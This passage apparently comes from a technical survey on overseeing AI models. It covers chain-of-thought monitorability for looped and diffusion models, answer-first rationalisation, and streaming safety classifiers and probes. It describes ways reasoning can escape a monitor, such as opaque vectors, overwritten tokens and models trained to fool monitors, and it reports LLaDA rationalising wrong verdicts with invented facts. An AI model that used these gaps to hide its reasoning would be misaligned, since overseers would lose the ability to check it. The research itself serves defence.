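One response is to translate the vectors back into words. The simplest tool, the logit lens, applies the model's output layer to an internal vector and lists the tokens it would predict. In experiments by Ferreira and colleagues, training a monitor on these translations made it as good on maths questions as one reading ordinary written reasoning. The translations often contained numbers from the actual calculation. On commonsense questions, they were mostly unreadable fragments and didn't help the monitor. SIM-CoT's purpose-built decoder did no better, and on the commonsense questions it produced the same pattern, beginning with "People", for every vector.

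If a model's vectors are translated into text and the model then reasons through that text, the words can become a code once training optimises them to carry the vectors' contents. Redwood Research therefore doesn't let such text reset its count of opaque depth.

Developers could also limit the depth itself. Redwood Research wants AI companies to calculate and disclose it. Unlike with behavioural tests, a company can do this from the design before spending anything on training. However, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gets a high figure because of some long but trivial computations, which Redwood Research regards as a flaw in the definition. A looped model can also run with more loops than it usually had in training, so a useful limit would have to cover the greatest depth that a company uses in deployment. OpenAI has promised not to accept further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit" without new ways to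 show that its models are aligned, but it hasn't said what the limit is.

A depth limit does not help when a model has learned to write less or to choose its words carefully. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) addresses this with an extra training stage that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's output. The reward uses mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. It involves no monitor, which matters because a model trained to satisfy a monitor may learn to fool it. The method improved monitorability in all three models tested, whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, one through compression, one through training against a monitor and one through fine-tuning on synthetic documents.

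Rewarding a chain of thought for how well it predicts the answer might suit looped models, which still write one but may simply not need to put much in it. The reward can't guarantee that the text is complete, since reasoning can predict an answer well and still omit the motive behind it. The method also can't be applied during the latent phase of a continuous-thought model, which produces no text to reward.

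## Chain-of-thought monitoring of diffusion models

When a model generates text left to right, later tokens can't influence earlier ones. Reasoning written after the answer therefore can't have helped to produce it. Reasoning written before the answer can't have been influenced by the answer's tokens, but it may still be a rationalisation, since the model can settle on an answer internally before it writes anything.

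Neither inference holds for a diffusion model. Suppose a response works through a calculation and ends with "42". The sampler may have filled in the calculation first and the 42 last, or it may have filled in the 42 on the third pass and then written a calculation to fit. Both orders can produce the same finished text. If the model can overwrite tokens, a monitor that reads only the finished text also misses any that appeared for a few passes and were later overwritten.

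In LLaDA, long reasoning still has to go through readable tokens. DiffusionGemma also sends vectors from one pass to the next, and in a June 2026 transparency study, Google DeepMind investigated whether those vectors could hide long reasoning.

### Reading the vectors between passes

Engels and colleagues began with opaque serial depth, the longest chain of computation that passes through no readable state. For a context of 256,000 tokens, an automatic tool gave an upper bound of 21,235 for Gemma 4 26B A4B. DiffusionGemma's depth is 608,016, or 28.6 times Gemma 4's, if nothing that travels between passes is readable. If the intermediate states are readable, the count restarts at each pass and the depth is 23,571, or 1.1 times Gemma 4's. The higher figure assumes all 48 passes, but a typical canvas takes 12 to 16, which would still make the unreadable chain roughly seven to ten times as deep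 as Gemma 4's.

Anyone can read the tokens on the canvas, but the vectors are harder. Each one blends the candidate tokens for its position, weighted by probability:

$$s=\sum_v p(v)\,e_v,$$

where $p(v)$ is the probability of token $v$ and $e_v$ is the vector that represents it at the model's input. In principle, the model could store information in the exact pattern of thousands of tiny probabilities, where no reader would find it.

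Engels and colleagues tested this by erasing the pattern. They kept the probabilities of the most likely tokens, spread the remaining probability evenly over the rest of the vocabulary, and passed the resulting vector to the next pass. For example, if a position has "nine" at 60%, "eight" at 30%, "twelve" at 2% and the other 8% scattered, a 3% cut-off keeps the probabilities of "nine" and "eight" and spreads the remaining 10% evenly. The next pass then receives no information that "twelve" was more likely than the other tokens below the cut-off.

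They did this at every position and in every pass, on tests of coding, competition maths and graduate-level science. Performance didn't fall when they kept only the eight most likely tokens, or only tokens with a probability above 3%. Stricter cut-offs tended to lower the scores. A follow-up post, *Does DiffusionGemma do latent reasoning*, attributes most of that loss to an artefact of the sampler and finds that keeping the single most likely token is enough for good performance, with rare exceptions.

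A readable token can still carry an unreadable message, so the researchers also checked what the surviving tokens were. They ran DiffusionGemma on 800 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, for up to four canvases each. They counted a token as explained if it matched a final token within ten places of its position, or was among the 50 tokens closest in meaning to such a final token. With the 3% cut-off, more than 85% of tokens were explained even in the first passes, which means most were early guesses at the text to come. This definition is generous, but it covers only about 1,000 of the 262,000 tokens in the vocabulary, so few random tokens would qualify.

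The top-eight version was harder to interpret because many of its tokens fit none of the categories, especially in late passes, when the model is almost certain of one token and the other seven are probably noise. Engels and colleagues couldn't rule out that those seven carried hidden reasoning. The 3% result makes this less likely, because the model did just as well without them. But benchmark averages could hide a few problems where the discarded information matters, and the researchers list finding such problems as open work.

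### Monitorability compared with Gemma 4

Engels and colleagues then ran both models through the open-source monitorability tests from Guan and colleagues, giving the monitor the chain of thought and the final output. The two models' scores were similar.

Only six of the twelve datasets allowed a comparison. On five others, at least one model reacted too little to the change in its prompt. The last dataset tests whether a model lies about having read a chart that the researchers removed, and DiffusionGemma never lied. The comparison therefore covers hints, a user's mistaken opinion and known solution methods, but not deception.

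DiffusionGemma also wrote shorter chains of thought than Gemma 4 on every test. Longer chains are generally easier to monitor, which makes DiffusionGemma's similar score a little more impressive. The researchers couldn't equalise the lengths because neither model lets a developer set a thinking budget.

The most serious limit is the length of the responses, which ran over many canvases. A finished canvas can't change, so DiffusionGemma's reasoning is still left to right from one canvas to the next. A chain of 2,560 tokens takes ten canvases, and a monitor can rely on the order of those ten even if the order within each is unknown. Nobody has tested whether monitorability holds when all of the reasoning and the answer fit in a single 256-token canvas. This case would be much more common with larger canvases.

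Engels and colleagues also warn that their result might not hold for other diffusion models. The weighted average biases DiffusionGemma's vectors towards the embeddings of real tokens, and a different design might lack that bias. Heavy reinforcement learning that rewards only the outcome could also make the vectors more opaque.

### Reasoning out of order

Even when a model's states are readable, it can be hard to work out how it got from one to the next. *How transparent is DiffusionGemma and why it matters*, the researchers' summary post, makes this distinction, and their case studies show why it is important.

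In one example, a diffusion model had to say how many square numbers there are between 400 and 800, giving the answer first and the reasoning after it. By step 4, its most likely answer was 9. Over the next three steps, the model worked out the square roots of the endpoints further down the canvas, and the answer changed to 8 with much higher confidence. (The squares run from 21² = 441 to 28² = 784, so 9 is right only if 400 itself counts.) A monitor that read the finished text as if it had been written left to right would mistake the reasoning for an after-the-fact justification, even though the answer changed while the model was writing the reasoning.

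Sometimes the model doesn't make this kind of correction, and an early answer "locks in" before the reasoning has converged, particularly when changing it would shift all the following tokens by one place. The model may need to stay uncertain about the answer long enough to correct it.

The same prompt produced what the researchers call *sequence smearing*. At step 3, the model gave roughly equal probability to two versions of the text, one with a single-digit answer and one with a double-digit answer, most likely 12, which moved every later token one place along. By step 4, only the single-digit version was left. *Token smearing*, a smaller effect, occurs when the model predicts a word before settling its position. When asked for a function that checks for balanced brackets, DiffusionGemma spread the word "bracket" across much of the function's description before converging on the final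 positions. The researchers saw no smearing when each token depended directly on the one before, as in a Collatz sequence.

Smearing could be a problem because a model that holds several candidate texts at once can compare them without writing any of them out in full. A monitor could see the candidates' tokens in the intermediate predictions but might struggle to assemble them into separate lines of thought. So far, Engels and colleagues have found smearing only between candidates that differ in spacing. They also looked for it between two candidates with quite different meanings but found no convincing example.

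In the case with the clearest consequences for monitoring, the prompt told DiffusionGemma to continue a Fibonacci-like sequence but to write "Gold" wherever a number's last digit was 3. The model needs the real digit to compute the next terms, but the digit mustn't appear in the output. When DiffusionGemma succeeded, it often wrote the 3 first, kept it until the later terms settled, and then replaced it with "Gold". The finished text therefore contained no trace of a digit that the calculation had needed. At other times the 3 became fixed and "Gold" never became the top prediction.

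The task is harmless and the hidden step is a single digit, so this example is weak evidence of how much a diffusion model could hide this way. But it shows that the final text can leave out a token the calculation needed, even though every intermediate state was readable, whereas a left-to-right model would have kept the 3 in its output.

### Answers that settle before the reasoning

In many responses from diffusion models, the chain of thought appears before the answer, but the model settles the answer before generating most of that reasoning. The evidence comes mainly from LLaDA.

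A masked diffusion model predicts every masked position in every pass, so a researcher can read its current best answer at any time. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Language Models Know the Answer Before Decoding*, did this on grade-school maths problems, counting only responses that ended up correct. When LLaDA kept its most confident predictions and worked in blocks of 32 tokens, it predicted the right answer halfway through in 24.2% of cases. Adding the word "Answer:" to mark where the answer should go raised this to 75.8%. When the sampler chose at random which predictions to keep, over a single block of 256 tokens, the figure was 97.2%. However, about half of the text is already visible halfway through, so an early prediction may still draw on much written reasoning.

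*Answer First, Reason Later* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence by measuring when tokens are committed. A token is committed once it is visible and the sampler never masks it again. A response is *answer-first* if its answer commits before the median token of the reasoning printed above it. On competition maths problems with a canvas of 512 positions, 73.9% of LLaDA's responses were answer-first. The answer typically committed 23% of the way through, and 77% of the reasoning tokens committed after it.

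LLaDA can't revise a committed token, so text committed after the answer can't have caused it. A monitor with access to the commitment order can therefore rule out that text as a cause, but it can't conclude that the answer was a guess. As Yeom and colleagues point out, the network reads the whole question in every pass, so an early answer may rest on several full passes of computation that produced no readable text.

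Asking for more reasoning didn't prevent this. On 1,069 grade-school problems, adding "Let's think step by step" raised the share of answer-first responses from 15.9% to 24.5% and slightly lowered accuracy. Lengthening the canvas from 512 to 1,024 positions reduced the share of LLaDA's reasoning that committed after the answer from 77% to 2%. For Dream, which began as an autoregressive model, that share never exceeded 2% on the competition problems. But when Yeom and colleagues gave the models a template with a one-token slot for a multiple-choice answer, both LLaDA and Dream filled the slot within the first 2% of the process. Having a diffusion model fill in a form with an answer field may have the same effect.

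Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Out of Order*, found the opposite pattern in some conditions. They prompted LLaDA to print its answer first and varied the difficulty of the arithmetic. The answer to $X+Y+Z$ appeared around step 10 of 256, and the answer to $(X-Y\times Z)\times W$ around step 203. The sampler keeps confident predictions first, and LLaDA was less confident about hard answers, so the sampler filled in easier reasoning tokens before them. When the researchers forced the same model to write from left to right, both answers appeared by about step 13.

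Monitoring matters most on hard problems, but difficulty alone doesn't ensure that a diffusion model settles its reasoning before its answer. LLaDA got only 27.5% of the competition problems right on the 512-position canvas, yet it still committed most answers early. Yu and colleagues found that the tendency to settle reasoning first weakens when the answer and the reasoning are about equally difficult and when the response is long. *Rethinking Reasoning with Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Horvitz, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) also reports that free-order decoding often produces a wrong answer first and a rationale for it afterwards.

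A developer can force the model to write its reasoning before its answer. Yeom and colleagues let LLaDA commit tokens only within 16 positions of the leftmost gap. Although this restricts the order in which the model can generate tokens, it eliminated answer-first responses on the competition problems and raised accuracy by 8.1 percentage points.

Delaying the answer can also lower accuracy. In *Reasoning or Rationalization?*, Devasier (2026) had LLaDA judge factual claims against evidence supplied in the prompt. The model settled its verdict within the first few steps, even when told to write the justification first. When Devasier blocked the verdict until 90% of the justification was in place, accuracy dropped from 86.2% to 71.9%. The model often had the right verdict early on, then lost it as errors built up in its justification. Judging a claim against supplied evidence takes much less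 step-by-step work than competition maths, which may explain why the delay hurt here but helped in maths.

DiffusionGemma generates most of the kinds of text tested in a partly left-to-right order. In *Neither Parallel Nor Sequential*, Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026) recorded the pass in which its sampler first accepted each token and compared this with the token's position. On their scale, 1 means strict left-to-right order and 0 means no relation. Maths, code, factual answers and open-ended prose scored between 0.43 and 0.60, while JSON data scored about 0. They didn't measure answers separately, and Engels and colleagues leave open how often DiffusionGemma writes an answer and then justifies it.

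### From cutting prefixes to masking and refilling

Researchers can test whether a model's answer depends on its chain of thought by changing the chain of thought and seeing whether the answer changes too. In the standard tests for left-to-right models, they cut the text off at some point and let the model continue.

In an *early answering* test, the researcher keeps the first $k$ sentences of the reasoning and asks for the answer immediately. If the answer is the same for every $k$, including $k=0$, the written reasoning probably didn't matter. *Beyond the Last Answer* (2025) uses a variant that lets the model finish its reasoning from each cutting point and compares the answers. In a *resampling* test, the researcher removes one sentence and everything after it, then generates many new continuations. If the model reaches the original answer in 90 of 100 continuations that keep the sentence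 but in 40 of 100 that replace it, the sentence matters a great deal. *Thought Branches* (2025) repeats the resampling to measure a sentence's resilience, or how readily its content comes back after removal.

All these tests depend on a fixed generation order. When text is generated left to right, cutting it off before a sentence removes everything the sentence could have influenced and keeps everything that could have influenced the sentence. Neither is true on a diffusion canvas, where later text can influence earlier text. The text above the cut may have been written to fit an answer below it, so even a short prefix can contain the answer's influence.

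The natural replacement is to mask part of the finished canvas and let the model refill it. A researcher can hide the answer and keep the reasoning, or keep the answer and hide the reasoning, which a left-to-right model can't do directly. Devasier ran both tests on LLaDA:

1. He fixed a wrong verdict in place and let the model write the justification. In 56% of cases, the model rationalised the wrong verdict, usually with faulty logic and sometimes with invented facts. In the other 44%, it wrote a justification that contradicted the verdict, which a monitor could notice.
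2. He then fixed those corrupted justifications in place, masked any words that gave the verdict away, and let the model refill the verdict. Its accuracy was 57.3%. With justifications written by human fact-checkers, it was 97.1%.

The second test shows that LLaDA's verdict can depend heavily on a justification that is already there. It doesn't show that the justification produced the verdict in an ordinary run, where the verdict usually came first. For a left-to-right model, a prefix test comes close to showing both whether the verdict can depend on the justification and whether it did, because the model continued from that same prefix in the original run. For a diffusion model, the refilled canvas may be a state that never occurred in the original run, so the test also needs a record of the order in which tokens were committed.

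Masking one word at a time also reveals very little, because the model can usually infer the word from the surrounding text. *Remask, Don't Replace* (2026) describes a method that remasks doubtful tokens during generation. In one configuration on grade-school maths, only 1.2% of the remasked positions were filled with a different token. A useful test has to mask whole steps, along with later repetitions of their results. Choosing what to mask is difficult. *The Answer Is Not the State* (2026) remasked selected reasoning tokens and compared the effect with masking the same number of other tokens. Neither of its two ways of scoring tokens found a small set that was sufficient.

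DiffusionGemma adds a complication because it has no masks and redraws every position in every pass. A researcher would have to replace the chosen passage with random tokens, keep the model from changing the rest, and clear the vectors, which might otherwise still contain the deleted text.

Rewinding avoids some of these problems. Engels and colleagues suggest restarting generation from an intermediate denoising step, which is the closest equivalent of resampling because the model passed through that state. In the square-number example, a researcher could restore the canvas and vectors from step 4, when the answer was 9, and generate a hundred new endings. If nearly all of them reached 8, the later reasoning would be reliably correcting the answer. If they split between different answers, chance would play a large part. This test requires some randomness in the sampler. LLaDA often runs without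 any, which would make every ending the same.

### Several lines of reasoning at once

Like diffusion models, some left-to-right models write reasoning in parallel. They split a problem into branches, work on them separately and then merge the results. A monitor can read each branch in order, but it needs a record of which branches the model merged.

*Multi-Stream LLMs* (2026) lets the branches interact. It fine-tunes a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model to write ten streams in parallel: one for the input, one for the visible answer and eight for internal thinking. Each pass adds one token to every stream, and each new token can draw on earlier tokens from all ten. The passes happen in a fixed order, so a monitor that aligns the streams step by step can still recover which tokens came earlier.

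In tests of covert behaviour, a monitor reading the internal streams identified the type of behaviour 44% of the time, compared with 26% for the original model's reasoning. The internal streams also contained a relevant concern missing from the visible answer in 44% of everyday scenarios, up from 6%. The first result is weak evidence, because the margins of error overlap and a 44% identification rate is still poor. The second is clearer, but the model was trained on synthetic conversations that gave each thinking stream a role, so it may have learned to state concerns from them. The ten-stream format does not ensure that this habit would survive further training.

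### What a monitor should log

The final text remains the most useful record, and in the tests so far it was about as informative for DiffusionGemma as for Gemma 4. It also takes the least space to store and is the only record that existing monitors can process without changes.

Logging the intermediate canvases would catch cases like the 3 that became "Gold". For DiffusionGemma, the log should include the likely tokens at each position, and a 3% cut-off is a sensible starting point. With 12 passes over 256 positions, recording only the most likely token at each position produces 3,072 entries for a canvas that yields at most 256 tokens of text. Engels and colleagues note that this would make a monitor's prompts much longer and more expensive, and suggest dropping duplicates and tokens similar to the final ones. They list as an open question whether the extra material helps a monitor at all.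 *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (2026) gives one reason to keep it anyway. It estimated how much each token contributes to the output at every denoising step and found patterns that an analysis of a single pass would miss.

Recording the order in which tokens are committed takes little space. For LLaDA, the log needs only the number of the pass in which each token became permanent. DiffusionGemma needs a fuller log because its sampler can withdraw tokens it has accepted. Asaria and colleagues counted 4,524 withdrawals in 600 responses, and only 220 responses had none. A log of only first acceptances would give the wrong history for some tokens. The log should also mark padding, because the sampler accepts it early, which can make a mostly left-to-right response look as if the model wrote it backwards.

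Even a complete log gives no order for tokens accepted in the same pass. In most of the task types that Asaria and colleagues tried, DiffusionGemma accepted between 13 and 26 tokens per pass. If an answer and the last line of its calculation arrive in the same pass, a monitor can't tell whether either one influenced the other. Accepting fewer tokens per pass would give a finer record but lose some of the speed that makes diffusion models attractive.

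## Classifiers and probes that watch a response being generated

A chatbot's reply usually appears on screen while the model is still writing it, so a provider that wants to keep dangerous text from the user has to check the reply as it grows. Researchers call this streaming moderation. After each new token, a classifier scores the text so far, and the provider cuts the response off if the score passes a threshold. Holding the reply back for a single check at the end makes every user wait, and checking it after the user has read it is too late.

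Streaming classifiers mostly check for text that would help a person do harm, such as instructions for making a chemical weapon, while chain-of-thought monitors check for signs that the model itself is misbehaving.

### Stopping a response partway

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) of Anthropic trained one classifier to check prompts and another to check responses. The response classifier is a language model with an extra output. At every token, it estimates the probability that the *complete* response will be harmful, given the opening so far. If $y$ is 1 for a harmful response and 0 for a harmless one, the main part of the training loss is

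$$\sum_{T'=1}^{T}\mathrm{BCE}\left(y,\;p(y=1\mid t_{1:T'})\right),$$

where $t_{1:T'}$ is the first $T'$ tokens of a response with $T$ tokens, and BCE (binary cross-entropy) is the standard penalty for wrong yes-or-no probabilities. Every opening carries the label of the whole response.

Once a classifier stops a response, the user never sees the rest, so a low score later can't undo a high one. During training, Sharma and colleagues therefore switched gradually from using each token's own probability to using the highest probability so far. This makes sense for a left-to-right model, because the text that caused the high score also stays in the response.

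A version built for everyday use blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts of kinds it hadn't been trained on, while the model alone blocked 14%. The version raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%.

A bug in an earlier test shows why it matters to stop a flagged response promptly. For a time, people Anthropic had invited to attack the system could receive up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged a response. One of them submitted what at first appeared to be a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past the safeguards on nearly every question. In fact the classifier had worked, and the bug had let the text continue.

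Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reduced the system's compute and made it harder to bypass. Their classifier reads the response together with the prompt, since some dangerous responses look harmless on their own. In front of the classifier, they added a linear probe that reads the guarded model's activations in every layer at every token. For a 27-billion-parameter model, such a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with only 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations.

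The probe can be oversensitive because it doesn't stop anything by itself. It sends suspicious exchanges, about 5.5% of traffic, to a larger classifier, and a weighted average of the two scores determines whether the exchange is flagged for refusal. In training, the probe's score at each token is an average over the latest 16 tokens, so one odd token can't trigger a flag. In a month of silent testing on real traffic, the whole system flagged 0.05% of requests for refusal.

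### Single tokens, likely futures and hidden sentences

Alibaba's Qwen team took a different approach with Qwen3Guard-Stream, an open classifier that labels every token safe, controversial or unsafe. It asks whether the text is *already* unsafe, so its training data has to mark the point where each response crosses the line. Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, located that point automatically:

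1. They cut a harmful response off after each token and had several models write continuations.
2. They marked the token as a candidate if at least 85% of the finished texts were unsafe or controversial.
3. A second model then judged the opening alone, without guessing what might follow.
4. The first token that failed both tests became the boundary, and it and every later token received the harmful label.

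In use, the classifier raises an alarm only when two tokens in a row look harmful. In about 86% of 813 harmful responses, the first alarm fell in the sentence that human annotators had picked. Responses with reasoning traces were harder, and the classifier caught the harmful content within the first 128 tokens in about 67% of them.

Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, argue that a classifier shouldn't wait for the line to be crossed. Their StreamGuard estimates how harmful the likely continuations are:

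$$V(x,y_{\le t})=\mathbb{E}\left[\,O(x,\;y_{\le t}\,\|\,\tilde y)\,\right].$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_{\le t}$ is the response so far, $\tilde y$ is a possible continuation, and $O$ is a judge that scores the completed text from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful). To make the training targets, four models each wrote four continuations of an opening. If the judge gives 12 of the 16 completed texts a score of 1 and the rest 0, the target is 0.75. An opening like "The first thing to" gets a low target even if the original response turned out to be harmful, because most of its continuations are harmless.

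With 8 billion parameters, StreamGuard reached an average F1 of 81.9 on six benchmarks, compared with 80.4 for Qwen3Guard-Stream at the same size. (F1 combines the share of harmful responses that a classifier catches with the share of its alarms that are correct.) I put little weight on this gap because the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Stream scores 81.0, higher than the 8-billion-parameter version. A version of Qwen3Guard that reads complete responses scores 83.6, better than both streaming classifiers. The timing results are a little more persuasive, since StreamGuard missed 4.9% of 813 responses entirely, while Qwen3Guard-Stream missed 7.9% of the same set. But the harm begins in the first sentence in 91% of those responses, so the test is weak evidence about how well either classifier handles responses that turn harmful late.

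*SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checks a response sentence by sentence. The provider holds each new sentence in a hidden buffer. While the model writes the next one, SentGuard checks everything up to the end of the buffered sentence, and the user sees that sentence only if it passes. The checks add little delay after the first sentence. Across five benchmarks, SentGuard caught 90.5% of harmful responses within two sentences. It also flagged 7.41% of safe responses at some point, and as many as 15.2% on individual benchmarks.

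These systems differ in what they predict, but they all depend on the same two properties of left-to-right text:

| System | What it scores | Use of the readable prefix | Use of final tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional Classifiers | Chance that the full response will be harmful | Training on unbroken openings | A stop is permanent |
| Constitutional Classifiers++ probe | Activations at each token | Smoothing over the latest tokens | Old scores stay valid |
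| Qwen3Guard-Stream | Whether the text is already unsafe | Labels need a first unsafe token | All text after that token counts as unsafe |
| StreamGuard | Average harm of likely continuations | Continuations only add text at the end | Continuations keep all existing tokens |
| SentGuard | Text up to the latest sentence end | Needs complete sentences in order | The user has read the released sentences |

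### A 600-token response

If a model writes a 600-token response from left to right, a token-level classifier has 600 points at which it can stop the response. DiffusionGemma writes the same response in three canvases of 256 positions, the last only partly full, so a classifier can check finished text three times, after tokens 256, 512 and 600. It could also check the unfinished drafts. At 12 to 16 passes per canvas, there are 36 to 48 of these, or slightly fewer, since a partly filled final canvas tends to need fewer passes, according to the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report*.

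The simplest option is to wait until each canvas is finished. A finished canvas is ordinary text that will never change, so every classifier in the table works on it without retraining. A token-level classifier can score all 256 prefixes in one pass. The provider still gets 600 scores but can act on them only three times, once after each canvas.

How serious this loss is depends on what the user sees. If the harmful part starts at token 100 on a left-to-right model, a classifier that needs 20 tokens to react stops the response at token 120, and the user may have read those 20 harmful tokens. DiffusionGemma will have written 156 harmful tokens by its first checkpoint, but the user will have read none of them if the provider holds the canvas back until the check is done. The wait is short, since the model fills a canvas in about the time Gemma 4 takes to write 35 tokens. SentGuard's arrangement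 carries over well, with the classifier checking one canvas while the model works on the next.

The provider must check each canvas before displaying it, though. Otherwise it could leak a full canvas of 256 tokens, twice the maximum that the bug in Anthropic's test let through.

This option gets worse as blocks get longer. LLaDA would give 19 checkpoints for the same response if run with 32-token blocks, but only one, at the end, if run as a single block. Streaming moderation would then be the same as moderating complete responses.

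A provider could instead score the unfinished drafts. For DiffusionGemma, it should use the model's most likely token at each position, which Engels and colleagues found is usually a guess at the final text nearby. The canvas that the sampler passes on is much harder to read, because every position the sampler hasn't accepted holds a random word. Still, token smearing can put the same word in several places at once, and none of the classifiers above was trained on text like that.

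Stopping early also has little benefit if the user can't see the canvas. Stopping on the fifth pass instead of the twelfth saves seven passes of computation but doesn't reduce the user's exposure. Drafts are more useful for catching content that never reaches the finished text, like the digit 3 that DiffusionGemma replaced with "Gold". They would also matter for a model with a very long canvas, where waiting for the finished text takes a lot of computation.

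### Alarms about text that later changes

Scoring drafts creates a kind of false alarm that can't happen with a left-to-right model. Suppose a user asks for safety advice about a medicine, and the finished answer will begin "Do not take this with alcohol". In an early draft, "take this with alcohol" may be in place while the first two words are still unsettled. A classifier might correctly flag that draft as dangerous advice. The next pass fixes the sentence, but if a stop is permanent, the user gets a refusal.

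This can happen even to tokens that DiffusionGemma's sampler has accepted. *One Block Ahead* (2026) describes acceptance as binding for only one step, and Asaria and colleagues found that the sampler often withdraws it in later passes. A classifier applied only to accepted tokens would therefore avoid some but not all false alarms.

More checks also give a classifier more chances to flag a harmless response. If it wrongly flags one text in a thousand, three checks on finished canvases would stop at most 0.3% of harmless responses, while 48 checks on drafts could stop up to 4.8%. The true figure would be lower, because consecutive drafts are nearly the same and a classifier that is right about one is usually right about the next. But Anthropic's whole system flags only 0.05% of requests, so even a small part of that increase would be noticeable.

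One remedy is to adapt Qwen3Guard-Stream's rule and require an alarm on two *passes* in a row instead of two tokens. This would help with words that appear briefly and vanish, but less with a mistake that lasts several passes, such as the wrong answer of 9 to the square-number question, which DiffusionGemma took three passes to correct. A stricter rule would amount to waiting for generation to finish, since DiffusionGemma's stopping rule already requires two passes to agree.

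I think the better remedy is for an alarm on a draft to trigger a further check without stopping the response. The alarm could send the canvas to a larger classifier, which would decide based on the finished text. The first probe in *Constitutional Classifiers++* already works this way, and its errors use some extra computation but don't cause refusals.

The remaining option is to retrain the classifier on unfinished text. A developer could take labelled responses, mask a random share of the tokens in each (or, for DiffusionGemma, replace them with random tokens), and keep the original labels. It would be better to save drafts from actual runs, because samplers settle the most certain positions first, so the unfinished positions in a real draft aren't random.

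The labels are a bigger problem. A nearly empty draft of a harmful response can look exactly like a nearly empty draft of a harmless one. If both are equally common in training, an ordinary loss pushes the classifier towards a score of 50% on each, which is useless. Cunningham and colleagues met the same problem with responses that share a harmless opening, and solved it by giving the tokens different weights in the loss:

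$$w_t=\frac{\exp(\bar z_t/\tau)}{\sum_{t'}\exp(\bar z_{t'}/\tau)}.$$

Here $\bar z_t$ is the probe's smoothed score at token $t$, before conversion to a probability, and $\tau$ controls how sharply the weight concentrates on the highest scores. Tokens that the probe rates as harmless get almost no weight, so it can give a harmless opening a low score with little penalty, even if the response later becomes harmful. But a confident high score on a harmless response gets a large penalty. With passes in place of tokens, the same weighting would let a classifier give low scores to early drafts that contain no evidence of harm.

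StreamGuard's target also needs only a small change. It is the average harm over possible completions, and an unfinished canvas can be completed in many ways too. The developer would complete each draft many times, 16 to match the original procedure, and average the harm. The completions would have to come from a diffusion model, since StreamGuard's four models can only add text at the end. Qwen3Guard-Stream's labels are harder to adapt because a canvas has no chronologically first unsafe token. A2D avoids a separate classifier by training the diffusion model itself to signal harm with an end-of-text token.

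### Where to read a probe

A probe reads the model's activations rather than its text. Activations exist at every position in every pass, so unfinished text may be less of an obstacle for a probe than for a text classifier, but it is difficult to choose which position to read.

With causal attention, only the last position can reflect everything written so far, so it is the natural one to read. Qwen3Guard-Stream therefore judges a user's prompt at the token that marks its end. The probe in *Constitutional Classifiers++* reads each token of the response when it is the latest one.

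Attention on a diffusion canvas runs in both directions, so every position can reflect the whole canvas and none is the natural place for a probe. The last position is often a particularly bad choice. Engels and colleagues asked DiffusionGemma to explain photosynthesis in two sentences. After a single pass, the model's predicted probability of padding was close to 1 at every position beyond 55. The finished answer had 50 tokens, so a probe on position 256 would have read only padding.

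The usual substitute is to average over positions. If $h_{s,i}$ is the vector of activations at position $i$ in pass $s$, the probe reads

$$h_s=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}h_{s,i}.$$

If only 5 of 256 positions contain anything suspicious, averaging shrinks their signal to about 2% of its original strength. Padding makes this worse, and it would have filled four fifths of the canvas in the photosynthesis answer. A probe on DiffusionGemma should therefore leave padding out of the average.

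Once DiffusionGemma finishes a canvas, a probe again has a natural point at which to read it. Before starting the next canvas, the model processes the finished one again with causal attention and stores the result. During that pass, each position reflects only the text before it, as in Gemma 4, and a probe could read all 256 positions with very little extra computation. In the 600-token example, this happens after the first and second canvases, and the provider would have to run one extra pass to check the third. A probe trained on Gemma 4 would need testing to see whether it works there without retraining, since fine-tuning has changed the weights.

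### Counting hesitation

A diffusion model also gives a probe more data, because it produces new activations for the whole response in every pass. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *D²-Monitor*, asked whether the sequence of passes is more informative than the last pass alone.

They found that averaging the passes usually helps, though not by much. On WildGuardMix, a set of harmful and harmless prompts with many disguised attacks, averaging raised a linear probe's F1 by 1.0 to 3.3 points on three models and lowered it by half a point on the fourth. The more useful finding was that the probe is much more likely to be wrong on prompts where its score stays close to the boundary between safe and unsafe for several passes.

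D²-Monitor turns this into a rule. Let $d_s$ be the probe's signed distance from the boundary in pass $s$. The hesitation count is the number of passes in which the distance is smaller than a margin $\tau$:

$$n_\tau=\sum_{s=1}^{S}\mathbb{1}\left[\,|d_s|<\tau\,\right].$$

If $n_\tau$ is no larger than a limit $\lambda$, the small probe decides by majority vote over the passes. Otherwise, a larger probe takes over and reads the shortest unbroken run of passes that contains all the hesitation.

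For example, suppose the distances over eight passes are 0.8, 0.5, 0.1, −0.2, 0.6, −0.1, 0.7 and 0.9, where positive means unsafe. Passes 3, 4 and 6 fall within a margin of 0.25, so the hesitation count is 3. If the limit is 2, the larger probe processes passes 3 to 6. If the limit is 3, the small probe classifies the prompt as unsafe by six votes to two.

The larger probe trains only on examples where the small probe was uncertain. To find these examples, Liu and colleagues split the training data into parts and scored each part with a small probe trained on the others. If they had scored the small probe on its own training data, it would have been more confident than it would be on new examples, because it had already been trained on the correct labels.

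They tested the method on four versions of LLaDA. The table gives F1, averaged over the safe and unsafe classes, for the variant whose larger probe uses attention over the passes:

| Model | WildGuardMix, last pass only | WildGuardMix, D²-Monitor | ToxicChat, last pass only | ToxicChat, D²-Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B-Base | 83.7 | 89.1 | 74.6 | 88.3 |
| LLaDA-8B-Instruct | 86.6 | 89.3 | 76.0 | 90.1 |
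| LLaDA-1.5 | 87.9 | 89.4 | 75.0 | 90.4 |
| LLaDA-2.0-mini | 76.1 | 83.5 | 79.8 | 87.4 |

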